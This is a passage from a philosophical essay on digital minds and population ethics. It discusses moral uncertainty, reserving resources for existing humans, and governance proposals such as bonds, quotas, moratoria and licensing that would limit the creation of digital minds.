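The method can also override views that protect existing humans. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a view that counts only people who exist in both outcomes, and 1% in total utilitarianism. Both theories count the human loss of 36,000 in Shift, but only total utilitarianism counts the new minds, so each adds an expected 0.01. Shift therefore becomes better than Keep once it contains more than 3.6 million new minds. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. Total and critical-level theories, however little credence we have in them, come to outweigh average, variable-value and person-affecting views as the numbers grow.

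Greaves and Ord note that the direction can change if the added lives are mediocre. In the example, suppose we move a tenth of the 1% credence in total utilitarianism to a view with a critical level of 25. Each new mind then contributes −0.015 instead of 0.01, and Shift is worse than Keep however many minds it contains. Whether to create billions of marginal minds could therefore depend on how someone divides her last 1% of credence, and few people could state that division precisely. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would rather reject the method than accept overpowering, but they still think the method is more plausible than its rivals.

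Their results don't cover theories that leave some outcomes unranked, such as critical-range views, or theories that don't assign amounts of value. Absolute priority below a threshold is also hard to fit into their framework, because no finite number can represent a loss that outweighs every possible gain above the threshold.

Uncertainty may support a human share more directly. Shulman and Bostrom think the most plausible way to handle it is to reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think digital minds would probably make better use of those resources.

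### Proposals for limiting creation

Shulman and Bostrom test whether a restriction on digital minds is fair by asking whether we would accept it for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they had. We might require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or allocate permits by quota. If people could copy themselves, we might make them share their vote with the copies, so that a person and their 99 copies each had a hundredth of a vote. Similar limits on digital minds might then be acceptable.

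Requiring creators to post a bond would address human shares whatever population theory we accept. If a mind will be at level 1 and needs 24 more units to have enough, its creator would have to set aside those 24 units in advance. For 3,125 minds, the creators rather than the public would provide the 75,000 units. The bond could be very large for minds that might run indefinitely. At a real return of 2% a year, a fund needs 50 units to provide 1 unit a year permanently. Other people might still lose out if creators' spending raised the price of land or electricity.

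How well a quota protects humans depends on how much welfare we then transfer to the new minds. With a quota of 1,000 minds, if we only have to raise each mind to 25, one-for-one transfers leave the thousand humans at 76 on average. If we follow square-root prioritarianism and equalize everyone's welfare, humans fall to 50.5.

Others have proposed a temporary halt to creating digital minds. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Mogensen and his co-authors cite him on the danger of digital suffering, and also mention proposals by Susan Schneider, Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Birch. The review *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the organisation Conscium published an open letter asking for responsible approaches to research that could lead to conscious machines.

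*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind we allow to exist. Sentient digital minds would have to be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and show when they wanted to leave their circumstances. Like James Griffin's description of a decent life, these standards concern abilities, so they don't guarantee any particular level of welfare.

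*Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes between preventing the creation of digital minds, protecting their basic interests, and integrating them into society with rights such as owning property or voting. These aims compete, and integration would put human shares most directly at stake. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* lists ways to discourage creation without banning it. Governments could tax systems with features that suggest they matter morally, hold developers liable for mistreating them, or require further tests and licences as the evidence grows stronger. Companies might then avoid those features or conceal them. If they concealed them, humans would keep their resources only because nobody had recognised the minds' claims.

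Few experts seem likely to support new laws of this kind for now. *Digital minds governance* reports interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, almost all of whom opposed legislation at this stage. Several US states have considered bills to ban legal personhood for AI systems, and all 27 experts who discussed these bills had concerns about them. Such bills could prevent digital minds from claiming property in court, but they would not limit how many digital minds companies create. Anthropic's published measures, such as letting some models end abusive conversations, are also precautions about how existing systems are treated.

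These proposals would limit creation mainly because of suffering, mistreatment, ignorance about which systems are conscious, and the risk of exhausting public funds. None appeals to priority for the worse off or to a threshold of enough. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* comes closest. It argues for preventing the creation of digital minds until conditions change, and one condition it considers is evidence that their lives would be "(highly) positive in expectation". Requiring only "positive" lives would set a critical level of zero and allow minds whose lives are barely positive, while requiring "highly positive" lives would exclude those minds and leave somebody to decide how high to set the level.
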